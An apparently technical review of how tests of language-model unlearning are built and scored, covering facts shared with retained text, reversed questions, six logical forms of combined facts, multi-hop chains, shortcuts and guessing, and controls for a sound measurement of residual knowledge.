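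Some of the questions are faulty. Jiang and colleagues checked the results for 100 passages from each collection and found that only 76 per cent of the news triples and 61 per cent of the book triples matched the text. The generated answers were more accurate, at 91 and 84 per cent, because the question writer also saw the passage. Even so, a model that had forgotten nothing would fail the questions with unfaithful answers, about one in six for the books. This helps explain why the model trained on the books gave a complete reference answer to only 4 per cent of the questions.

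### How much the overlap distorts the score

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of the shared facts by running the news audit with and without them. The full audit had 126,224 questions, of which 56,615 came from facts that the retained articles also stated. Removing those questions reduced the number of detected cases of remaining knowledge by 71 to 73 per cent, depending on the unlearning method. Under a looser criterion that accepts any answer with the same meaning, the number fell by 58 to 59 per cent.

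The average scores changed less. Across four unlearning methods, including the shared facts raised ROUGE by 19.7 to 26.1 per cent and the score based on meaning by 32.4 to 35.2 per cent. For the task vector method, for instance, ROUGE was 0.28 with the shared facts and 0.22 without them.

A higher score means more remaining knowledge, so the shared facts make unlearning look less effective than it is. In one passage, Jiang and colleagues conclude the reverse, that uncorrected tests overestimate the effectiveness of unlearning. This contradicts their own discussion of false positives, where a test counts knowledge the model was allowed to keep as a failure to forget.

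They also found that, after the task-vector method, the model gave a complete answer to 24 per cent of the questions about shared facts and 7 per cent of the rest. The retained articles may have helped to preserve the shared facts during unlearning, or these may be facts that come up often, which a model learns better from the start. Counting the complete answers to the same questions before unlearning would distinguish between these explanations.

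Deleting shared facts from the audit suits a publisher who wants its book out of the model and has no claim to facts that others have published. It doesn't suit Ada Venn, who wants the model to stop revealing her employer whatever the source. If a retained news article also names her employer, the program deletes that fact from the audit and nobody checks it. For her, the right response to a match between the graphs would be to remove the matching sentence from the retained text.

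The comparison also finds only identical triples. Suppose the staff page to forget states where Ada Venn works, while according to the retained pages she directs the Glacier Lab and the lab belongs to the Norrholm Institute. The two graphs share no triple, so the question about her employer stays in the audit. A model that infers the right answer from the two retained facts would then fail, even though it was allowed to keep them. A program could first infer new facts from the retained graph, as Wu and colleagues do for their invented family, but it would need a list of rules and reliable triples, and at least a quarter of these triples are wrong.

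### The same answer as leakage and as damage

These tests disagree about more than how far from the target fact to sample. Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget Ada Venn's employer. A tester asks which lab she directs, and the model replies "the Glacier Lab". It can also still state that the lab is part of the Norrholm Institute.

| Test | Verdict on the answer "the Glacier Lab" |
|---|---|
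| Yang and colleagues | Correct. The question doesn't need the target triple, so losing the answer would be damage. |
| Wu and colleagues | Leakage, because the answer and the lab's place in the Institute together imply the target. |
| Wei and colleagues | Evidence of leakage, with a strength that the judge decides. |
| Jin and colleagues | Leakage, because the target would be Ada Venn herself and everything about her should go. |
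| Dahal and colleagues | No verdict. The lab is too close to the Institute for the question to be in the retained set. |
| Jiang and colleagues | Leakage if only the text to forget mentions it, and no question at all if the retained text does too. |

If the developer makes the model forget the lab as well, the first two verdicts change places.

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, one target is the mother of Charles III, and the matching same-answer question asks for the mother of his brother, Prince Andrew. The answer to both is Elizabeth II. Gradient ascent with retained data reduced the probability of the right answer about Andrew from 0.49 to 0.33, no better than a guess, and Yang and colleagues count this as a failure. KLUE reduced it only to 0.43, which they count as a success. But anyone who knows that the two men are brothers can infer Charles's mother from Andrew's. By the deep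 standard, then, gradient ascent may have closed a route to the target that KLUE left open. Closing every such route would take at least three more deletions, one for each of the king's siblings.

Unlearning methods also differ on whether to keep facts related to the target. NEDS trains the model to keep the most closely related ones. *UIPE* (2025) reports better results from removing knowledge that correlates strongly with the target, on the grounds that a model can reconstruct the target from it. A developer can't both keep and remove the same fact, and whichever test they use will be biased towards one method.

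Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues avoid the clash by leaving supporting facts out of their checks for damage, so those checks would miss a method that deletes too many of them. Reporting three scores would be more informative: one for the target and its consequences, one for facts that everyone agrees the model should keep, and one for the supporting facts. A low third score could then be a good sign for someone who wants privacy and a bad one for someone who uses the model to look up laboratories.

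## Reversed questions and other logical forms

In the graph, a fact and its reverse are the same triple, but a language model may be able to recall the fact in only one direction. The program that checked the invented family used rules that derive a husband fact from a wife fact, whether or not the model could do the same. When a tester asks the model reversed questions directly, the result depends partly on how well the model can reverse facts.

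### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used invented celebrities to demonstrate the problem. They trained OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on short statements, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The name always came first for 30 of the facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

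When a question followed the order used in training, the model answered correctly 96.7 per cent of the time if the description came first and 50.0 per cent if the name came first. When the question reversed the order, it answered 0.1 and 0.0 per cent correctly, respectively. For facts trained with the name first, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name.

This is probably because these models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington trains the model to recall her film given her name, but not her name given the film. GPT-4 can reverse a fact when the prompt states it, so the model doesn't lack the logic.

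Berglund and colleagues found the same gap in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79 per cent of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33 per cent, even though they counted a question as answered if any of ten attempts was right. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name. Because GPT-4's training may have taught it to withhold information about private people, they repeated the test on Llama-1 models without such training. These also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

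Later work suggests that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it when the question is reversed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To separate storage from retrieval, they first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the passage in which it originally appeared. For the facts that passed this check, GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions correctly and 74 per cent of the reversed ones. The 9-point gap shrank to 2 points when the model could reason before answering. On multiple-choice questions, no model did noticeably worse when the question was reversed, and most did better.

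These results are consistent with the near-zero scores for the invented celebrities. GPT-3 was trained on those facts in only one order, whereas a fact on Wikipedia has probably appeared in both orders somewhere in a model's training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders largely removes the failure, and concludes that word order causes it, not a misunderstanding of how a relation inverts.

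Training a model on both orders doesn't necessarily give it a single fact that it can use both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions to 45.0 per cent with one version of the training and 86.4 per cent with another, but accuracy fell to zero when the training never required the models to predict the celebrity's name. The models' internal activations for a fact and for its reverse also remained far apart. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, although their tests can't rule out a more complicated link between them.

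### Forgetting in one direction

If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, an unlearning method that trains on "Where does Ada Venn work?" may not change the model's answer to "Who works at the Norrholm Institute?" Model editing has a similar problem. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing a fact in one direction failed to change it in the other.

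The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose a developer tries to make GPT-4 forget the 1,573 celebrity parents, but the attempt has no effect. If a tester then asks only for the children, the model will fail 67 per cent of the questions, just as it did before, and the tester will wrongly report that it has forgotten two-thirds of the facts.

The usual control is to discard any question that the model couldn't answer before unlearning. The tester must also score the two directions separately. A stricter test would also include the reversed questions in multiple-choice form, because Calderon and colleagues' results imply that a model can recognise a reversed answer it can't produce.

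The reversed question must also be a proper inverse of the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always produce a valid statement. Swapping can also produce a question with many right answers, like the one about who works at the Norrholm Institute.

Dahal and colleagues apply the main control, and their results show quite clearly that reversed facts survive unlearning. Before unlearning, Llama answered both kinds of question about equally well, with a forgetting score of 0.096 on reversed questions and nearly the same on direct ones. NPO raised the direct score to 0.635 but the reversed score only to 0.209. NEDS scored perfectly on direct and multi-hop questions but reached only 0.725 on reversed ones.

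*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* finds a much larger gap on 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and a reversed one asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The researchers unlearned the facts with direct questions only, then repeated the run with reversed questions included. The table gives the percentage of facts that the model still knew:

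| Method | Direct, after direct training | Reversed, after direct training | Direct, after training on both | Reversed, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 12 | 24 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 8 | 96 |

PDU is designed to maximize forgetting while keeping damage within a limit. RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when the model processes the material to be forgotten.

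A tester who asked only direct questions would have judged all four methods successful after the first run, although three of them left almost every fact available in reverse. RMU was trained on direct questions, which all name the shuttle, and afterwards any mention of "Challenger" with a capital letter disrupted the model, while "challenger" in lower case did not. When asked which letter of the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, for example, the model produced a string of repeated words. Reversed questions can't name the shuttle, since that is the answer, so they didn't trigger the disruption and the model could still answer them.

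Adding reversed questions to the training fixed the problem for NPO and most of it for PDU. However, that run also used a richer set of retained questions, which may explain some of the improvement. The reversed questions also no longer tested an unfamiliar form, since the model had trained on other wordings of them.

The reversed scores after direct training may also be too high. The answer to all 25 reversed questions is either the disaster or its shuttle, and a fact counts as known if any one of 15 wordings elicits it. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost soon after launch could answer "Challenger" without knowing about the 73 seconds. Asking which shuttle broke apart after some false number of seconds would test this. If the model still answers "Challenger", its answer to the true version isn't evidence that it knows the time.

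### Six ways to combine facts

A reversed question uses one fact and a chain joins two or more end to end, but facts can also combine in other ways. Qian and colleagues test six logical forms in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. Four come from LogicBench, an older reasoning test with nine rules. The researchers dropped the other five rules, three because simpler rules can be combined to replace them and two because they only rearrange or restate a sentence. They added one form for aliases and one for shared properties.

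| Form | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | If p then q, and if q then r, so if p then r | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? (Europe, through France) |
| Rule applied to a case | If p then q, and p is true, so q is true | Every Seeker in the game of Quidditch must catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker. What must he do? |
| Alias | A is B, and A has a property, so B has it | Ada Venn publishes as A. V. Lind. Where does A. V. Lind work? |
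| Intersection | A and B have a property in common | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (They are owls) |
| Elimination | p or q, and p is false, so q is true | The Minister for Magic is Fudge or Scrimgeour. If it isn't Scrimgeour, who is it? |
| Backward reasoning | If p then q, and q is false, so p is false | All Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X doesn't. What follows? |

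The example about A. V. Lind is invented. The others follow cases in the paper, although some state facts that the original question leaves the model to supply.

The researchers built one set of questions from MQuAKE's facts and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books. For the books, a language model extracted facts from passages and sorted them into types, including relations between two entities, general rules, and lists of mutually exclusive options. A question's logical form determines which facts it can combine. A chain needs two facts in which the object of one is the subject of the other, an intersection needs two entities with the same property, and elimination needs a list of options.

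A language model then wrote a question from each group of matching facts, with instructions to leave out the bridge entity. After filtering, the MQuAKE set had 500 questions of each form. Three graduates in computer science and telecommunications checked 50 questions of each form, mainly to see whether each could be broken down into the single-hop questions it was supposed to combine. They gave the MQuAKE questions an average of 98.4 out of 100 and the book questions 99.2. Three language models rated logic, clarity and naturalness, giving averages between 91.7 and 98.9.

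### Why forget quality can be negative

Forget quality is one minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before, so it is negative when accuracy rises. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent gives minus 20 per cent. This can happen because the measure includes questions that the model got wrong before unlearning. On MQuAKE, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 82.9 per cent on single-hop questions and 65.8 per cent on multi-hop ones. The two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, started at 60.6 and 64.3 per cent on the multi-hop questions. Each model therefore got more than a third of the multi-hop questions wrong, and any of these that it answers correctly after unlearning offset some of the forgetting in the score. If Qian and colleagues had kept only the questions that each model answered correctly at the start, accuracy before unlearning would have been 100 per cent and forget quality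 could not have been negative.

Attention shifting scored minus 16.3 per cent on Llama's chains, which means accuracy rose. If the chains started at the multi-hop average of 65.8 per cent, it rose to about 76.5 per cent. The method draws the model's attention away from the material to forget, and also trains it to attend more to important words in the retained material, which might help it follow a question with several parts.

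### Which forms survived

On Llama, the task-vector method's forget quality was 63.5 per cent on chains but 27.6 per cent on backward reasoning. If the model's accuracy on both forms started at the multi-hop average, it still answered about 24 per cent of the chains and 48 per cent of the backward questions after unlearning. With 500 questions of each form, that difference is too large to be due to chance. Testing only chains would make the method look more than twice as effective as testing only backward reasoning would.

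No single form was hardest to remove for all six methods. The results vary with how a method works:

| Methods | What they act on | Forms that resisted most |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO, task vector | The weights, using whole answers to forget | Elimination, consistently among the hardest on all three models |
| PALU, attention shifting | Particular words in the answer or the text | Often backward reasoning and rules applied to a case |
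| RMU | Internal activations | Varied from model to model |

PALU evens out the scores of the most likely next words at the points where the model would begin to give a sensitive answer, which makes the model less certain there. Both PALU and attention shifting relatively easily removed answers reached by elimination, but their forget quality was sometimes negative when the model had to apply a rule to a case or reason backward.

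One possible reason for this difference is that the two forms have different kinds of answers. The answer to an elimination question is usually a name, such as "Fudge", and a method like PALU may make that very name harder for the model to begin. The answer to a backward question is a conclusion, such as "X isn't one of Dumbledore's students", which doesn't contain the forgotten answer. Comparing forms that have the same answers would test this explanation, but the benchmark's questions don't allow it.

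A method can also achieve high forget quality by damaging the model. PALU had the best overall score for Llama on MQuAKE, at 93.0 per cent, but it left the model with about half its original performance on a general test of reasoning. RMU kept 99.2 per cent of Llama's general performance but removed little of the target knowledge. The task-vector method was between them on both measures.

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten facts from the unlearned models. They often succeeded, in many cases more easily with multi-hop questions than with single-hop ones.

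### Questions that supply their own answers

The weakness of the six forms is that some questions can be answered without the forgotten fact. Asking what Harry Potter has to do "as a Quidditch Seeker" tells the model that he is a Seeker. It then needs only the rule that Seekers catch the Snitch, which would remain even if unlearning had removed every fact about Harry. The instruction to leave out the bridge entity, here "Quidditch Seeker", was meant to prevent this.

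Backward questions can give away even more. The published example states that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that X will not, then asks what follows. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore can answer it, because both premises are in the question. If many of the MQuAKE questions have this form, the task-vector method's low score of 27.6 per cent partly shows that Llama could still reason, which it was supposed to keep doing. That would also fit the negative scores, since a method that made the model read more carefully would raise its accuracy on questions that include their premises.

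Elimination questions let the model guess. If the question rules out Scrimgeour, a model that remembers any other Minister for Magic will probably say Fudge, who holds the office for most of the story. The books also have other ministers, so the reasoning is valid only if the question or the model limits the options to two.

Guessing limits how high forget quality can go. If a model's accuracy is a before unlearning, and g once it has lost the fact completely but can still guess, the highest possible forget quality is 1 − g/a. For example, if a is 65.8 per cent and g is a third, the maximum is about 49 per cent. A method that scores 45 per cent on elimination and 80 per cent on chains may therefore have removed nearly everything that either form can detect. A fair comparison of forms would need the maximum for each one.

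The human check doesn't settle this, because the graduates checked whether a question could be broken down into single-hop questions, not whether a reader could answer it without answering those. The language models that rated the questions on logic and clarity might not have noticed either, since a question that states all its premises is logical and clear.

A simple control would be to replace the names in each question with invented ones. If Llama concludes just as often that X isn't a student when "Dumbledore" becomes "Professor Harrow", the question didn't test its knowledge of the books. For elimination, a tester could estimate g by asking the unlearned model the same question about an office that wasn't targeted for unlearning and whose holders the model doesn't know.

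The forms also differ in what they would reveal to someone who wanted the forgotten fact. An alias question is a realistic leak, since a stranger might well know Ada Venn only by her pen name. Someone who asks whether she works at the Norrholm Institute or Halden University, and adds that it isn't Halden, already has the answer. The answer to a backward question about her employer would usually be a statement about where somebody doesn't work. A developer who wants to protect her should therefore worry more about failures on aliases and chains than about failures on backward reasoning, even if backward reasoning has the worst score.

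## Does a longer chain of facts reveal more residual knowledge?

The length of a chain might matter as much as its logical form. Shah and colleagues found that residual accuracy rose with every added hop for all twelve of their methods. If that holds generally, a tester should ask the longest question the model could answer before unlearning. Qian and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared single facts with two-fact chains. Both groups, and Choi and colleagues, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results can be compared.

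### Three studies on one scale

Dividing accuracy after unlearning by accuracy before it puts the results on one scale, on which 100 per cent means that unlearning changed nothing. The averages of Shah and colleagues are 20, 28 and 40 per cent at one, two and three hops. With TOFU's invented authors they are 22, 31 and 43. The other studies look less tidy, even for the same method:

| Method | Study | Single fact | Two-hop chain | Three-hop chain |
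|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Shah and colleagues | 16% | 24% | 37% |
| NPO with retained data | Choi and colleagues | 67% | 92% (two to four hops) | |
| NPO | Qian and colleagues | 28% | 39% | |
| Gradient ascent | Shah and colleagues | 20% | 24% | 37% |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | Choi and colleagues | 67% | 90% (two to four hops) | |
| Gradient ascent | Qian and colleagues | 28% | 17% | |
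| Task vector | Shah and colleagues | 29% | 46% | 64% |
| Task vector | Qian and colleagues | 41% | 37% | |

In six of the eight rows, models retain more of their original accuracy on chains than on single facts. Both exceptions come from Qian and colleagues. The studies differ far more in how much the model forgot overall than in the effect of the chain. After NPO, models retained between 16 and 67 per cent of their original accuracy on single facts, depending on the study, so only the direction of the change from left to right is worth comparing between studies.

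Whether chains or single facts show more residual knowledge depends partly on whether accuracy is measured relative to its level before unlearning. Before unlearning, Llama answered 82.9 per cent of Qian and colleagues' single-hop questions and 65.8 per cent of their multi-hop ones, averaged over all six logical forms. After NPO, it answered about 23 per cent of the single-hop questions and, if the chains started at that average, about 26 per cent of the multi-hop ones. These accuracies are nearly level, so the gap in the table comes mostly from the chains' lower starting accuracy.

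### Where the forgotten fact sits

The studies also put the forgotten fact at different points in the chain. Shah and colleagues make the model forget a person, and the forgotten triple is the last step in their one-hop and two-hop questions. The right answer is therefore that person's name, which unlearning tried to suppress. Choi and colleagues and Qian and colleagues make the model forget a link. When the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the chain ends in "Europe", an answer that unlearning did not target.

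That difference should matter most for methods that act on particular words. PALU, for example, intervenes where a sensitive answer would begin, and "Europe" isn't the sensitive answer. In Qian and colleagues' results, PALU and attention shifting both left chains more intact than single facts on all three models. The task-vector method, which changes the weights without singling out any word, left single facts more intact than chains on all three.

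In the study by Shah and colleagues, the position of the forgotten fact can change along with the length of the chain. The answer to one three-hop question, about the author of the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, is still Stephen King, but in the one whose answer is Tabitha King, he is an intermediate step. A cleaner test of length would keep the forgotten triple in the last position and add only retained facts before it.

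### A ceiling that the answers exceed

When answering a chain requires a forgotten fact, the model can't answer such chains more often than it recalls the forgotten facts, except by luck. The results of Choi and colleagues far exceed this limit. After NPO with retained data, Llama still ranked the right answer first for 66.8 per cent of the facts it should have forgotten, but for 90.0 per cent of the chains that pass through such a fact. A typical chain contains one forgotten fact, so the limit should be close to 66.8 per cent.

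How often does the model get the answer without the link? Write r for the share of chains whose forgotten link the model still recalls, c for its accuracy on those chains, and u for its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy on chains = r × c + (1 − r) × u

With r at 0.668 and c at its highest possible value of 1, u is 70 per cent. If c is instead 0.954, a more realistic value because it is Llama's accuracy on chains made only of retained facts, u is 79 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini recalled only 36.6 per cent of the forgotten facts but answered 88.5 per cent of the chains correctly. The same calculation gives it a u of about 88 per cent, compared with 90.2 per cent on retained chains, so losing a link barely changed its accuracy.

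The calculation assumes that the forgotten facts in the chains are typical of all the forgotten facts, and they may not be. The 3,000 multi-hop questions contain about 7,100 links, while the data set has 10,460 facts, so more than 3,000 facts appear in no tested chain. If the model remembered the facts in the chains much better than the others, the ceiling would rise, but it would have to reach about 90 per cent to resolve the puzzle, which seems unlikely. Reporting whether the model still recalls the forgotten link in each chain would show whether this is the case.

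The same arithmetic gives a much smaller excess in Shah and colleagues' study. Llama answered 20.1 per cent of the direct questions and 27.0 per cent of the two-hop ones, so u is at least about 9 per cent. Both studies have an excess to explain, but it is about eight times as large in the first.

### Whether models follow the chain at all

A model could give the last answer in a chain without working out the intermediate ones. Researchers were studying this possibility before anyone used chains to test unlearning. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model works out a hidden link internally. Their example asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the hidden link, or bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether mentioning him indirectly made the model recall him internally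 (the first hop) and whether stronger recall made it use what it knew about him (the second hop). For some types of relation, they found both hops in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second, and larger models improved only on the first.

Biran and colleagues then traced the first step to earlier layers and the second to later layers. Neither result rules out that the model can also reach the answer another way.

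Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to rule out shortcuts such as direct association. If a person and a country often appear in the same documents, a model can link them without any reasoning. The researchers built about 100,000 two-hop questions from Wikidata, then searched 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and deleted every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document, which left only 7,232 questions.

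The other shortcut is to guess from the wording. For a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, "the United States" is a good guess even for someone who has never heard of her. The researchers therefore also asked each question with a part left out, in this case once without her name and once without any mention of the birth year. If the model still answered correctly, they discarded the question for that model. They also discarded answers that listed several candidates or wrote out the year first.

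What remained was a measure of how often a model that knows both facts can combine them silently. For GPT-4o it was 7.6 per cent, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, 8.4 per cent. The bridge entity made an enormous difference:

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

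The low overall figures mostly reflect questions where the bridge is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. Only 166 questions go through a country. These models could therefore follow some kinds of chain well and others hardly at all, and the average for "two hops" depends on the mix of bridge types. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, although larger models in the study did only slightly better than smaller ones.

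The comparison with an uncontrolled test matters more for unlearning. The researchers made a second set of questions with nearly the same mix of relations but no protection against shortcuts, and scores on it were about three times as high. None of the three unlearning studies filtered out questions whose start and answer appear together in training text, so shortcuts could also account for a large part of what they measure.

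### Explaining the excess

The excess in Choi and colleagues' results most plausibly comes from direct memory of the combined fact. The entities in MQuAKE are well known, so *WALL-E* and Emeryville probably appear together in many documents about Pixar. Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked an older set of questions about celebrities. For 85 per cent of the questions, they found the celebrity and the answer together in at least one document of a single training corpus. For questions about the capital of the celebrity's country, the figure was 100 per cent. Unlearning the middle fact may leave such associations intact.

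The suspected shortcut from Jack Torrance to Stephen King is of the same kind. Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out chains from a novel to its main character to the character's creator, because the novel and the creator are likely to be directly associated.

Guessing adds to the excess when there are few possible answers. Qian and colleagues describe a model that can't name Tom Cruise's nationality after unlearning but can still name the continent of his country. A model that remembers only that he is a Hollywood actor would get the continent right. The chains of Choi and colleagues may also be easier to guess than the single facts. After NPO without retained data, which badly damaged the model, Llama ranked the right answer first for 11.0 per cent of the single facts and 21.8 per cent of the chains. For Phi, after gradient ascent alone, the figures were 1.3 and 12.3 per cent. A badly damaged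 model doesn't reason through two links better than it recalls one, so the chain answers must have been easier to get right by other means.

Guessing can also distort tests that try to bring back forgotten knowledge. Qian and colleagues asked their unlearned models each question five times with random sampling and counted a recovery if any answer was right. After NPO on Llama, this recovered 59.1 per cent of the multi-hop answers that unlearning had removed and 49.2 per cent of the single-hop ones. But five random picks from the six inhabited continents will include the right one about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also compressed the model's weights to four bits, which can undo small changes from unlearning, and asked each question only once. This recovered 81.8 per cent of the multi-hop answers and 82.3 per cent of the single-hop ones, leaving almost no gap for NPO. For RMU,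 however, the gap was larger with one attempt than with five, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

A model may also reach the answer through a different chain of true facts, as it could reach Tarn through the Glacier Lab. This is the most worrying explanation for Ada Venn, because the model would be using surviving knowledge about her. Choi and colleagues do not separate answers reached this way from answers recalled directly.

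The last possible explanation is that the measure is lenient, since a ranking can stay correct after the model has become too unsure to write the answer. This leniency may inflate the scores for both single facts and chains without explaining why the chains do better, because they also do better on ROUGE-L. Llama kept 88 per cent of its original ROUGE-L score on the single facts and nearly all of it on the chains.

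### Longer chains can look worse by selection

Most testers keep only questions that the model could answer before unlearning. This is necessary, but it creates a bias that grows with chain length. Long chains are hard to work through, so the ones a model answers correctly are more likely to have a shortcut, and unlearning tends to leave shortcuts in place.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 chains have a shortcut, whatever their length. Among the other 80, the model can work out 56 at two hops but only 24 at three. Suppose also that unlearning stops all the reasoning and leaves all the shortcuts:

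| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Answered through a shortcut | 20 | 20 |
| Answered by reasoning | 56 | 24 |
| Total answered before unlearning | 76 | 44 |
| Answered after unlearning | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the original accuracy left | 26% | 45% |

In this invented example, the share that remains rises from 26 to 45 per cent although the model forgot the target equally well in both cases. Shah and colleagues found similar figures of 28 and 40 per cent. A rise of this size is therefore compatible with length having no effect on the forgotten knowledge itself. This doesn't prove that selection caused their result, since many other invented numbers would not fit so well. Llama's accuracy before unlearning fell from 97.2 per cent at two hops to 84.1 at three, so the longer questions were at least harder for it.

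### What a sound test of length needs

Each of these problems suggests a control, and the controls have to work together.

A tester should first measure how often the model could guess. Asking the question with the starting entity removed, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did, gives a guess rate, g, and the tester should measure it separately for each type of answer. Suppose that a model knew everything before unlearning and truly kept 20 per cent of it at every length. If its direct questions end in personal names, with a guess rate of 2 per cent, it will answer about 22 per cent of them. If its chains end in continents, with a guess rate of 40 per cent, it will answer 52 per cent. The chains look more than twice as leaky. Subtracting the guess rate removes the illusion:

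share kept = (accuracy after − g) / (accuracy before − g)

For the chains this is (52 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 20 per cent. The tester can do better by choosing endings that are hard to guess. For example, a chain through France could end in the national anthem or the numeric country code, as many of the country questions of Yang, Kassner and colleagues do. The bridge would still be a country, which is a kind of bridge that models handle well.

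The next control, which Choi and colleagues used, is a set of chains with no forgotten link. These should match the other chains in length, relations and type of bridge, because a set with more years and fewer countries as bridges would be harder for reasons unrelated to unlearning. In their test, Llama kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on the retained chains and 92 per cent on chains through a forgotten fact. Dividing 92 by 97 gives about 95 per cent, which is the accuracy kept on the latter after adjusting for the loss on retained chains.

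A chained question differs from the direct question in wording as well as length, and unlearning often fails on new wording alone. A tester should therefore also compare a chained question, such as "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?", with several rewordings of the direct question that were not used for unlearning, such as "*The Shining* is the work of which novelist?" If the rewordings leak as much as the chain does, the test gives no evidence that the chain's length matters.

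Finally, the tester should keep only chains that the model could answer before unlearning and whose separate facts it also knew, then drop those it could answer with the start removed. The first filter alone would increase the share of chains that the model answers through shortcuts. Both filters together still miss direct associations between the start and the answer, because removing the start removes the association too. Detecting those requires searching the training text, which most developers of open models don't publish, or using a rough substitute such as a web search.

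Discarding every shortcut is the right way to test whether chain length matters. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should keep the shortcuts, because the answer "Tarn" is a leak even when it comes from direct memory. Developers should therefore report both the filtered results, to understand the method, and the unfiltered results, to estimate the leak.

### Models that write out their reasoning

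The results so far come from models that answer at once. Models can do much better when they write out the steps, because they can state the bridge entity and then use it to find the next fact. On the filtered questions, GPT-4o combined known facts 92.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned in writing, against 7.6 per cent when it did not. With written reasoning, the type of bridge mattered much less, and the model almost never failed where silent reasoning had succeeded. Increasing model size also improved results far more with written steps than without them.

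In tests of unlearning, written reasoning could either limit a model's score or raise it. A model that relies on its written steps has to state the forgotten link, so its accuracy should be no higher than its chance of recalling every link in the chain. In the test by Choi and colleagues, Llama recalled 66.8 per cent of the forgotten facts and 94.4 per cent of the retained ones, so it should get about 62 per cent right on a chain of average length. If it still scored 90 per cent, the final answer would not depend on the steps. But writing also gives a model more chances to find a fact that it can't produce at once. Calderon and colleagues found this for reversed questions, where reasoning before answering closed most of the gap with direct questions.

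The only relevant measurement is a small one by Shah and colleagues, who prompted Llama to solve their two-hop questions step by step. Accuracy after unlearning barely changed, but the original model had little to gain, since it already answered 97.2 per cent of these questions correctly without steps and 96.7 per cent with them. Those scores are far above GPT-4o's 7.6 per cent on the filtered questions, which is another hint that these two-hop questions didn't demand much silent reasoning. The experiment also used a prompt with worked examples on a model that answers directly by default, so it doesn't show how models trained to reason at length before answering would perform. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested such models.

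Such a test would have to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Before unlearning, Llama answered the Castres Olympique question by way of the United Kingdom. After gradient ascent with retained data, it wrote that the team's country of origin was France and then answered "Europe". A model could also write "France" in its reasoning and then decline to answer, and a tester who scored only the final line would record that as forgetting.

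### How long the chains get

Shah and colleagues stop at three hops to limit computation and keep the benchmark accessible. Choi and colleagues' questions have up to four hops because MQuAKE's do, but the published scores combine all lengths. Qian and colleagues join two facts in each chain. None of the three papers reports separate results that show whether a fourth or fifth link would reveal still more residual knowledge.

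Yang, Kassner and colleagues stop at two hops for a different reason, which applies to any careful test. Silent reasoning succeeded so rarely at two hops that they expected no successes at three. GPT-4o answered 438 of their two-hop questions correctly. If a third hop succeeded as rarely as the second, about 35 correct answers would remain, and only a few would be left in each group after splitting them by type of bridge and type of answer.

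## Invented entities compared with real ones

Chains of real facts are hard to interpret because entities such as *WALL-E* and Emeryville probably appear together in many documents, and nobody has a full list of those documents. A tester who invents the entities writes every text that mentions them, and so knows every fact, link and wording the model has seen about them. The model cannot have learned any of this in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. It usually learns the invented facts in fine-tuning, a shorter later stage of training on chosen material.

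A tester can also train a comparison model. One copy of a model learns facts about 200 invented people, and another copy learns about only 198 of them. The tester makes the first copy forget the other two people, then compares the copies. The second copy shows how often a model guesses right about those two people and what it can infer from the facts it was allowed to keep. In the test by Wei and colleagues, the best score an unlearning method could reach was unknown. With invented people, they could get that score by having their judge score the comparison model.

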